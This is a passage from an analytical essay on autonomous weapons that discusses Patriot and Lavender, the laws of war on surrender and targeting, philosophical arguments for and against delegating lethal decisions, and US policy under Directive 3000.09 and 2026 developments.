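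The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine true ones. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every alarm would be real and trusting it quickly would save lives.

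### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israeli officers reportedly spent less time on some people who were at home than the minute the Patriot crew had for a target that seemed to be coming at them. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly junior ones. A check of several hundred names had reportedly found that about 10% were wrong. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

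If that is what happened, the check could hardly have caught the software's most likely mistakes. Checking that a target is male removes women the software has marked, but it doesn't remove a man who shares a militant's name or uses a militant's old phone. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

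The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

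The two accounts partly concern different things, since the officers described what they did and the military mostly described what its rules require. Six anonymous witnesses can't establish how the whole army worked, though they had used the system themselves and their descriptions agreed on the main points. Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people as targets. The military similarly says that this software helps analysts, who make the decision.

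Israel hasn't published records of how long each officer took or how many names he rejected. Such records would settle part of the dispute, but they would still be ambiguous, because an officer who rejects almost nothing may have excellent software or may not be checking. Airports test their screeners with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. An army could similarly add names it knows to be wrong to its target lists, provided that it removed any that officers approved before anyone acted on them. The share that the officers caught would be a direct measurement of *c*.

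## Arguments for and against delegating the decision to kill

An officer who approves nearly every target that software proposes may add little to the decision. Some people see this as a reason to let machines decide, while others want to give the officer more time and better information. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers had worked out most of the arguments on both sides by 2015, years before robots attacked trenches in Ukraine. Some of these arguments depend on how well the machines work, but others would hold even if the machines never made a mistake.

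### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three rules of international humanitarian law apply to every attack, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The main text that sets them out is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. They may attack civilians only if, and for as long as, those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
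- **Proportionality:** attackers must not strike if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify their targets. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules.

The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, includes in this group anyone who is in enemy hands, is too badly hurt to defend themselves, or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

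Suppose a mortar crew is firing from a farmyard. To apply distinction, a machine has to recognise the mortar and tell its crew from the farmer's family. Proportionality requires weighing the likely deaths in the farmhouse against the value of destroying the mortar. That value is high if a battalion must use the nearby road within the hour, and close to zero if the crew has run out of shells. A camera cannot measure this value, and the law does not specify how many civilian deaths it would justify. Precaution may mean waiting until the family has left or using a smaller weapon.

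According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics mainly object that computers lack the human-level judgement needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Critics also consider some autonomous weapons too unpredictable for users to take proper precautions.

A defender of these weapons can reply that commanders should use them for tasks that require less judgement, such as submarine battles, where there are hardly any civilians. On land, a commander could replace the hardest judgement with a cautious rule, such as "never fire if there is an unidentified person within 50 metres of the target". The robot would miss many lawful chances to attack, but it would never have to weigh civilian lives against the military value of a target.

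In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) accepted part of this reply. He thought that machines could already tell a tank from civilian cars, but that they might not be able to pick out insurgents in a town for many years. He suggested that a machine might identify soldiers by looking for human-sized heat sources within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection. That rule would also pick out a farmer with a shotgun and an unconscious soldier lying next to his rifle.

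Better sensors and software would weaken the objection about distinction. They would help less with judging proportionality, because much of the missing information concerns the commander's plans and how much harm he may accept.

### A written offer of surrender

In the Kharkiv region in 2025, a human operator could read the cardboard sign on which Russian soldiers offered to surrender. Suppose a robot with a machine gun reaches a similar trench and has to decide by itself whether to fire. Three soldiers climb out with their hands up, one holding a written offer to surrender, and then another reaches inside his jacket.

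| Question | Kind of task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Are these people, and are their hands up? | Perception | Smoke, bad light and a small picture |
| What is written on the sheet? | Perception | Mud, handwriting and a foreign language |
| Does the offer come from all three? | Judgement | The other two may not have agreed to it |
| Is it genuine? | Judgement | Soldiers sometimes fake a surrender |
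| What is the man reaching for? | Perception | His jacket hides it |
| Is reaching for it a hostile act? | Judgement | He would move the same way to get a bandage or a grenade |

Reading the sheet may now be the easiest part, since ordinary phone software can translate a photographed sign. Judging whether a soldier is surrendering is harder because it depends on the soldier's intentions. Sparrow distinguishes three: to stop fighting, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so clear that missing it would be negligent. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit.

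Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised as *hors de combat* or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. This includes a soldier who clearly offers to surrender, provided that he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. An army therefore probably can't excuse an attack on him on the grounds that its robot couldn't read his written offer to surrender.

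Reaching into a jacket isn't clearly a hostile act, but throwing a grenade is. If the man throws one, he loses his protection. The other two should keep theirs unless they join in, because the article applies to each person separately.

If a man who seems to have surrendered reaches for something hidden, a human soldier five metres away might shoot because he reasonably believes he is about to die. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until the object is visible. Suppose ten out of a hundred such movements are attacks and a robot costs 30,000 dollars. By having its robots always wait instead of always fire, an army would avoid killing 90 men who had surrendered and would lose at most ten robots, worth 300,000 dollars.

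But the enemy can exploit a robot that always waits. Soldiers could feign surrender by holding up a sheet whenever a robot appears, then start fighting again after it leaves. This is perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's trust in the laws of war, but a machine may be unable to recognise or report it. Some soldiers might also resume fighting in good faith. Sparrow thinks they may do so after a reasonable time if no unit is near enough to take them prisoner.

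DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* distinguishes between attempting, processing and completing a surrender. A robot that holds its fire deals only with the attempt, and someone still has to take the surrendering soldiers prisoner.

The commander who sends the robot has duties of his own:

1. Before the attack, he has to find out whether the robot can recognise a surrender, and consider how likely one is. It is quite likely at a trench that has been under fire for hours. If the robot can't cope, he should keep an operator on the link or choose another weapon. He should also arrange for someone to receive prisoners.
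2. During the attack, he has to stop the robot if he or his staff see the sheet, for example on a drone's video. If he has sent the robot beyond radio range, he won't find out about the sheet in time, so nearly all of his duty falls before the launch.
3. He may never order, or fight on the basis, that there will be no survivors.

Sparrow, who writes about ethics and leaves legal questions to lawyers, is unsure how far the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors extends. It may forbid only a deliberate refusal to let anyone surrender, or it may also require an army to keep surrender possible. On the broader reading, a commander would be wrong to send a robot that can't recognise surrender to hunt infantry, even if he regretted the limitation. The narrower reading seems closer to the ban's wording, but under it he would still have to do everything feasible to verify his targets.

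Designers could try to avoid the problem of recognizing surrender by having an autonomous weapon attack only people who are firing, since they clearly haven't surrendered. Sparrow points out that the enemy would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon was near. That would still help the attacker, but the weapon couldn't attack troops who were moving or waiting. He also considers radio beacons that signal surrender. These might work for ships and tanks, but few militias would issue them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to a machine.

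### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Human soldiers also miss offers of surrender, and some ignore them. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He gives six reasons:

- A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
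- Its sensors may see more than human eyes.
- It has no fear, anger or frustration to cloud its judgement.
- It needn't ignore facts that contradict its expectations. Arkin thinks this human failing contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988.
- It can combine more information in less time.
- It could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

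Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which included damaging property needlessly and hitting or kicking people. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. *Warfare* says they "would not report" him, which is stronger than the finding, because those who did not agree included people who were undecided.

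The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short of the law's standards, but it contains no information about machines. The first of Arkin's six reasons, that a robot can hold its fire because nobody is inside it, applies whether software or a distant operator decides when to shoot. An army can therefore get much of the benefit from remotely controlled robots, without delegating the decision to kill.

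Arkin could reply that operators have other weaknesses. He cites abuses involving remotely piloted aircraft and research on how distance makes killing easier. Fatigue and anger can also affect an operator in a cellar. A machine that judged surrenders more accurately than an operator would still save lives.

He also lists motives for killing civilians, including revenge, ethnic hatred, punishment and military usefulness, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. This is a good argument about a soldier who shoots a villager after losing a friend, but a much weaker one about massacres that leaders order. A robot would carry out such an order without hatred, and would refuse only if someone had built it to. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse orders.

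*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because authorisation and routine erode moral restraint. For example, an officer who starts a system every morning may gradually stop thinking about the people it will kill.

A soldier who panics endangers the people near him, while a software fault may affect every robot that uses the same version. Engineers can correct all of those robots at once, but only after someone notices the fault.

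Whether a machine is good enough depends on the standard. Sparrow describes three: what soldiers actually achieve, what soldiers would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose that 100 groups try to surrender, and that ordinary soldiers would recognise 80 of the attempts, conscientious soldiers 95 and robots 85. Replacing ordinary soldiers with robots would spare five more groups, but the robots would attack ten more groups than conscientious soldiers would.

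People who judge weapons by their results should prefer the robot to ordinary soldiers, but people who think an army owes surrendering soldiers a reasonable effort to spare each of them should reject it, because sending a machine doesn't reduce that obligation. An army could instead spend the money for the robot on making its soldiers more conscientious.

Better machines would strengthen Arkin's argument, but he is more cautious than many who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expects machines to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and lists recognising people who are *hors de combat* among the unsolved problems. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and wants to use the machines alongside soldiers in narrow situations. A fair test would present soldiers, remote operators and machines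 with the same surrenders and count the errors each makes.

### Fewer dead soldiers and easier wars

An army that sends a robot into a trench risks no soldier there. This is a powerful moral argument for uncrewed weapons, because commanders also have a duty to their own troops, but it is a weaker argument for letting machines decide whom to kill. Remote control already keeps the operator some distance away, so autonomy saves further lives mainly if it requires fewer operators near the front or lets an attack succeed when the control link fails.

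The same benefit could make governments more willing to fight. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that weapons that reduce a country's own casualties also make it politically easier to go to war. If few of its soldiers die, a government may have less trouble defending a war that achieves little. Such weapons may also shift risk from soldiers to civilians.

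More reliable machines would make this problem worse, because a government would be more confident of winning with few casualties. But the objection applies to nearly everything that protects an attacker's soldiers, including cruise missiles and remote-controlled drones. A defender short of infantry may also use robots to stop or deter an invasion. Russia's willingness to accept heavy losses in Ukraine shows that the prospect of casualties doesn't always restrain a government.

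Asaro's other warning, which applies more directly to autonomy, is that weapons able to open fire without approval could start or escalate a conflict that no leader wanted. He compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading drove the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military objections. Even if two armies tested their own systems thoroughly, they might not know how those systems would react to each other. Delays, limits on where a weapon may fire and human approval for the first shot would all help, though each would reduce speed somewhat.

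### Speed, jamming and the enemy's choice

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) opposes autonomous weapons but gives three reasons why promises of human approval might not last. Some fights may become too fast for people to keep up. Enemies will attack the links between weapons and their operators. And once one country can use weapons without human oversight, others will have a strong reason to do the same.

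The argument from speed is convincing when a missile is seconds away from a ship, but less so when a robot has spent two hours driving towards a trench. Someone may start shooting at the robot when it arrives, leaving no time to ask for permission to fire back, but then the army may lose only a machine. A delay matters more when the robot is protecting soldiers or when an enemy is about to escape.

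Jamming can prevent human approval, but far less often than it prevents remote driving, because a request to fire needs only a brief or slow link. If even that link fails, the commander can call off the attack or use a weapon aimed at a place he has already checked.

The argument that an enemy may be the first to delegate the decision to kill is harder to dismiss. If a defender's refusal to use autonomous weapons lets an invader win and kill civilians, that counts morally against the refusal. Still, an enemy's use of a weapon doesn't make it lawful, and the best defense against an autonomous weapon may be a jammer or a cheap remote-controlled drone.

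Arkin doubts that states could enforce a ban, and recalls the pope's unsuccessful ban on the crossbow in 1139. Asaro, by contrast, wants a treaty before many such weapons appear. Enforcement would be difficult, since a small software change can turn terminal guidance into autonomous targeting. But a ban can affect training, purchases and prosecutions even if some armies violate it.

Better machines would increase all three pressures. As Wood and colleagues note, people may begin to see the human as a bottleneck in combat. That view would make delegation more likely but would not by itself justify it.

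### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's own objection begins with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the war crime and considers three candidates.

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack wrong targets. If it has learned from experience, they may also have been unable to predict what it would do. Sparrow compares them with parents whose grown-up children have left home.
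- **The commander** accepted a risk when he launched it, as an artillery officer does when he fires a shell. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it seems to blame him for its choice.
- **The machine** can't bear the blame, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer from it.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. If autonomous weapons typically make this impossible, armies shouldn't use them. He compares the machines with child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them completely but aren't mature enough to bear full responsibility.

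One reply, made in *Warfare*, is that today's autonomous weapons are tools, since a person still decides to switch them on. An officer who releases a drone over a town can't blame its image-recognition program, just as he can't blame a shell. Arkin agrees that a human must always be responsible. The reply is convincing for current weapons, since none is known to have reasons of its own. After the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia that killed three people, investigators could still ask who had sent drones with that software towards a petrol station.

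*Warfare* concedes that the reply is weaker if the machine does something its user couldn't predict. An army could ask a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, so that somebody would have to answer to the victims' families. This would also reduce Sparrow's worry about unfairness, provided the officer understood the risks and was free to refuse. If his superiors pressed him to accept, he would be little more than a scapegoat.

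Even with ordinary tools, it may be hard to establish who is guilty. One person may have chosen the training pictures, another set the recognition threshold, a third drawn the target area and a fourth launched the drone. Each may have been slightly careless without committing a crime, and the drone may have destroyed the evidence. States can still owe compensation for the unlawful acts of their forces, but a family that received it still wouldn't know which person was to blame. Logs, named decision-makers and limits on software changes would make that easier to establish.

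Better machines can make it more or less fair to hold a commander responsible for what a weapon does. It is fairer if the weapon becomes more reliable and predictable, but less fair if the weapon learns and sets its own aims, even if it kills fewer people by mistake.

Adding a human operator doesn't always settle who is responsible. Sparrow describes a pilot whose computer displays aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because the display is wrong, it is unclear how much of the blame he deserves. This is a practical concern because people tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias).

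### The dignity argument

Some critics would object even to a machine that never misidentified anyone and whose commander accepted full responsibility. Asaro, quoted in Kahn (2022), writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He bases this on the human rights to life and due process. In his view, a person must determine that using lethal force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

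Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots in 2013. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes him as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power of life and death over people. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reports that he warned the Human Rights Council of "mechanical slaughter". Human Rights Watch argues that algorithms reduce people to data points and that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes.

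*Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes Heyns calling the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". This is one of his best-known statements, and people sometimes assume it applies more broadly. Police normally have to justify force against the particular person in front of them, whereas soldiers in war may lawfully kill enemy soldiers because of their status, without a hearing and often without seeing them.

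Artillery is a difficult comparison for the dignity argument because a gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the life of each person there either. Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons aren't the only ones that compromise dignity. She finds the concept of dignity ambiguous and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) goes further and calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

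A supporter of the argument can answer that the gunner, or the observer who directs him, has at least decided to attack that place at that time. An autonomous weapon that searches for people sorts them one by one, and nobody considers the result. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*, the article which that response addressed, concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

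The dignity argument is most plausible when a machine chooses individual people, and least plausible when it chooses between empty vehicles. More accurate software does not weaken the argument, but it could mean that more people die if governments act on it. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, a ban would protect some people's dignity but lead to other people's deaths. Someone who accepts Asaro's duty may still support the ban, but would have to defend those deaths.

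### One shot, one area or a whole mission

People on both sides often discuss "delegating the decision to kill" as if it were a single choice. A commander can delegate very different amounts:

| What he delegates | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| A single shot | Which man or vehicle to attack, moments before | How to steer, aim and time the shot |
| An area and a period | "Any soldier in this wood for the next two hours" | Which people fit the description, and when to fire |
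| A whole mission | "Take the village" | Where to go, whom to attack and in what order |

Delegating a single shot raises the fewest objections, because a person has assessed the actual target. Sparrow describes an autonomous weapon as "on a tight leash" when it acts soon after launch against a few targets already under observation. He compares it with a torpedo, which may take up to 40 minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders during that time, he calls its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime.

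A weapon on a "long leash" searches for targets that nobody had singled out when it was launched. By the time it fires, the commander's information may be out of date. If a group of soldiers has a chance q of surrendering in any hour, the chance that it surrenders within t hours is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If a group of soldiers has a 2% chance of surrendering in any given hour, the chance that it surrenders is about 0.02% during a 36-second drone flight, 4% over two hours and 38% over a day. The risk of attacking a group that has surrendered rises more slowly, because someone may take the soldiers prisoner and remove them from the area. But a weapon that searches for a day still needs to recognise surrender much more reliably than one that flies for 36 seconds.

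A commander could argue that a small enough overall risk makes it acceptable to let a weapon operate with little supervision. Sparrow doubts that an average is always enough. If the duty of precaution is owed to each person in danger, someone may have to check whether each targeted soldier has surrendered, and an estimate that only one target in a thousand will have done so would not fulfil that duty.

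A machine given a whole mission must also make choices about proportionality and precaution. It may choose to attack through an orchard instead of a street, which changes which civilians are in danger. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the commander may not have foreseen the targets or the plan. Arkin's argument for delegating narrow tasks offers little support for delegating a whole mission.

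### Meaningful human control and appropriate judgement

Campaigners have increasingly demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes this as a shift away from calling for a ban, but not a radical one, because some moral arguments support a very strict version of control. The phrase doesn't specify how much control is meaningful. Adam Cook aims to define it in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's law school.

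Asaro's strict version of the duty requires a human to make a "considered and informed decision" before each use of lethal force. A looser version would let a weapon choose among targets if people limited where, when and against what it could act, understood how it worked, and could step in. Some older automatic weapons come close to this. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that these weapons' users are nearby, can notice changes and can switch them off. Their targets, such as incoming shells, are also simple. AI, swarms and greater mobility make these conditions harder to meet.

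The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, and a commander can exercise judgement before launch but have no control afterwards. An operator can also have some control but little basis for judgement, for example with a stop button but a useless picture of the situation.

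The wording suggests roughly these results, though governments may interpret both phrases differently:

| Use | A human decision in every case | Looser meaningful control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone steers itself into a tank that its pilot has picked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles automatically | Probably, since it doesn't target people | Yes | Yes |
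| A robot shoots any soldier in a wood for two hours | No | Only if someone can follow events and stop it, and civilians are very unlikely to be there | Possibly, if the commander has good reason to accept the risk |
| Robots plan and carry out the capture of a village | No | Almost certainly not | The phrase alone doesn't rule it out |

Distinction, proportionality and precaution apply under every standard, so a "yes" in the table doesn't make a particular attack lawful. The standards differ most when the robot has no link to an operator. If the robot at the trench needed a human decision for every attack, it could not fire until an operator had seen the three soldiers and the sheet. Under the American phrase, a commander might send it without a link after judging that a surrender was unlikely. If the soldiers then came out with their hands up, he would have to defend both that judgement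 and his choice of a robot that couldn't refer the decision to him.

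## What governments and developers allow

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which has set the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Officials, campaigners and journalists cite the directive, sometimes for rules it doesn't contain. They also cite newer American texts with a different status, including a military doctrine, a presidential memorandum and an unfinished bill. A rule in force is much stronger evidence of what a government will delegate than a forecast of what the armed forces may need one day, because an officer who breaks the rule can face consequences.

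### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. The chair of the Geneva expert group made much the same distinction in September 2026.

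The directive bans neither kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that several news reports get this wrong. A 2018 US government paper says the "appropriate" level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

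Most of the firm requirements concern testing and approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to make the weapon fail. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and either break off the attack or request operator input if it can't. Lawyers must review it as well.

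Many weapons don't need this senior review. On a plain reading, the directive would treat the kinds of machine used or proposed for land combat like this:

| Machine | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed supply robot that drives itself | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones attacking a crewed base | Autonomous | No |
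| Supervised turret that protects a column of robots from drones | Autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches a wood for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry robot that shoots soldiers in its sector | Autonomous | Yes |

The sentry robot needs the review even if an operator is watching it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to targeting "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. American policy is stricter about machines that choose people as targets than about machines that choose drones or missiles, though it permits both.

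The small software change that turns a guided drone into an autonomous weapon also triggers the review. A weapon that has already passed can need another review if its algorithm, targets or environment change substantially. Engineers who retrain a drone's image model every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's decoys would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial. The directive calls for failures to be rare enough to be acceptable while the weapon still does its job, but leaves officials to work out the numerical thresholds.

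The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, report to it each year on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The directive has two large gaps. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad. The directive also leaves out systems that aren't weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover a program like Lavender unless the program were part of a weapon. CSIS wants to close the second gap by treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system itself.

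### "A human is always in the loop"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require every weapon to have a human operator in the loop. It sets out an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, which would be pointless if every weapon needed one. Pentagon officials nonetheless describe the rules as stricter than they are. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop when the armed forces used autonomous capabilities.

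The official may have been describing practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have never publicly confirmed whether the country has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's public position is that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx does both, so the claim holds only if the Pentagon doesn't count Phalanx as AI. The Pentagon also usually says that a human is in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but it hasn't defined which decisions are critical.

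### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. It didn't announce or publish the text. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates each action (in the loop) to systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them (on the loop). It also says the United States "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress with AI.

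That sentence is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. A commander who wanted a completely autonomous weapon would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

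Still, the forecast deserves more weight than a line in a speech, because doctrine affects what staffs train for and what they ask industry to build. The Joint Staff called the changes "significant" and described them as the result of several years of work, so the chapter is unlikely to be one person's addition. But the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't read the forecast in context.

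The new edition also expands the guidance on preventing civilian harm. Weeks before its approval, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the American military had labelled a girls' school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If so, a human reviewer could have caught the error only by checking something other than the old record. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could catch such errors, for example by checking each target against public maps and sending mismatches to a person.

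### The rewrite due in September

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it, which ran out on 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

The memorandum leaves the content of the rewrite open, but the new version must fit a wider policy on military AI, parts of which could support different rules. One part requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and a drafter who cared more about speed would shorten the reviews. Another requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch does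 not easily meet that definition, so a drafter who applied it literally could make the rules for such weapons stricter than they are now.

No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the date or issued the text quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, so some members may know more than the public. For now, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in force.

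*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the rewrite could signal a major shift. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, doubted in a letter to the Pentagon that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, a reasonable question given the Patriot shootings of 2003. He also warned that enemies might deliberately cause accidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Allies might then restrict American access to bases or airspace.

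Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the previous update in 2022, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is plausible for weapons that might hit their own side, because soldiers have strong reason to reject them. Soldiers have less incentive to do so when the people at risk are foreign civilians. Horowitz also wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

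The Senate's draft of the yearly defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, or to plan attacks with AI unless the planning includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would give this phrase from Directive 3000.09 the force of law and extend it to planning software, which the directive mostly leaves out, but would not make it any clearer. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. As of June, the draft had not reached the Senate floor.

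### A command for uncrewed weapons

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the team had set these deadlines:

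| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's powers, such as buying its own equipment, with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Put forward a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, although the name suggests weapons that decide for themselves. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, doesn't cover who chooses the targets. The command could meet every deadline with machines that people steer and fire by remote control.

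It may not meet them all. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the president can create one himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with US Space Command in 2019. That precedent favours the second view. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, though, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with fewer powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

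The US Army's instructions of 1 October call for faster fielding of autonomous systems for breaching obstacles, reconnaissance and resupply by boat, as well as autonomous combat vehicles and "fires", the military term for artillery and similar weapons. The deadline is the fiscal year that ends in September 2028. Several of these tasks would be part of a landing against enemy resistance. A breaching robot or supply boat can be fully autonomous without choosing anyone to kill, but an autonomous combat vehicle might choose its own targets.

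Project Agincourt's leaders also want to change how the Pentagon chooses which systems to buy in bulk. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that it will base the choice on competitions, exercises and performance in combat. But Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing before troops receive an autonomous weapon, so combat results would come too late to justify the decision to field it.

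### What other governments state

Israel, Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Israel also insists that a human approves every strike. Israel's two positions are compatible, because a government can have humans approve strikes today without promising to always do so.

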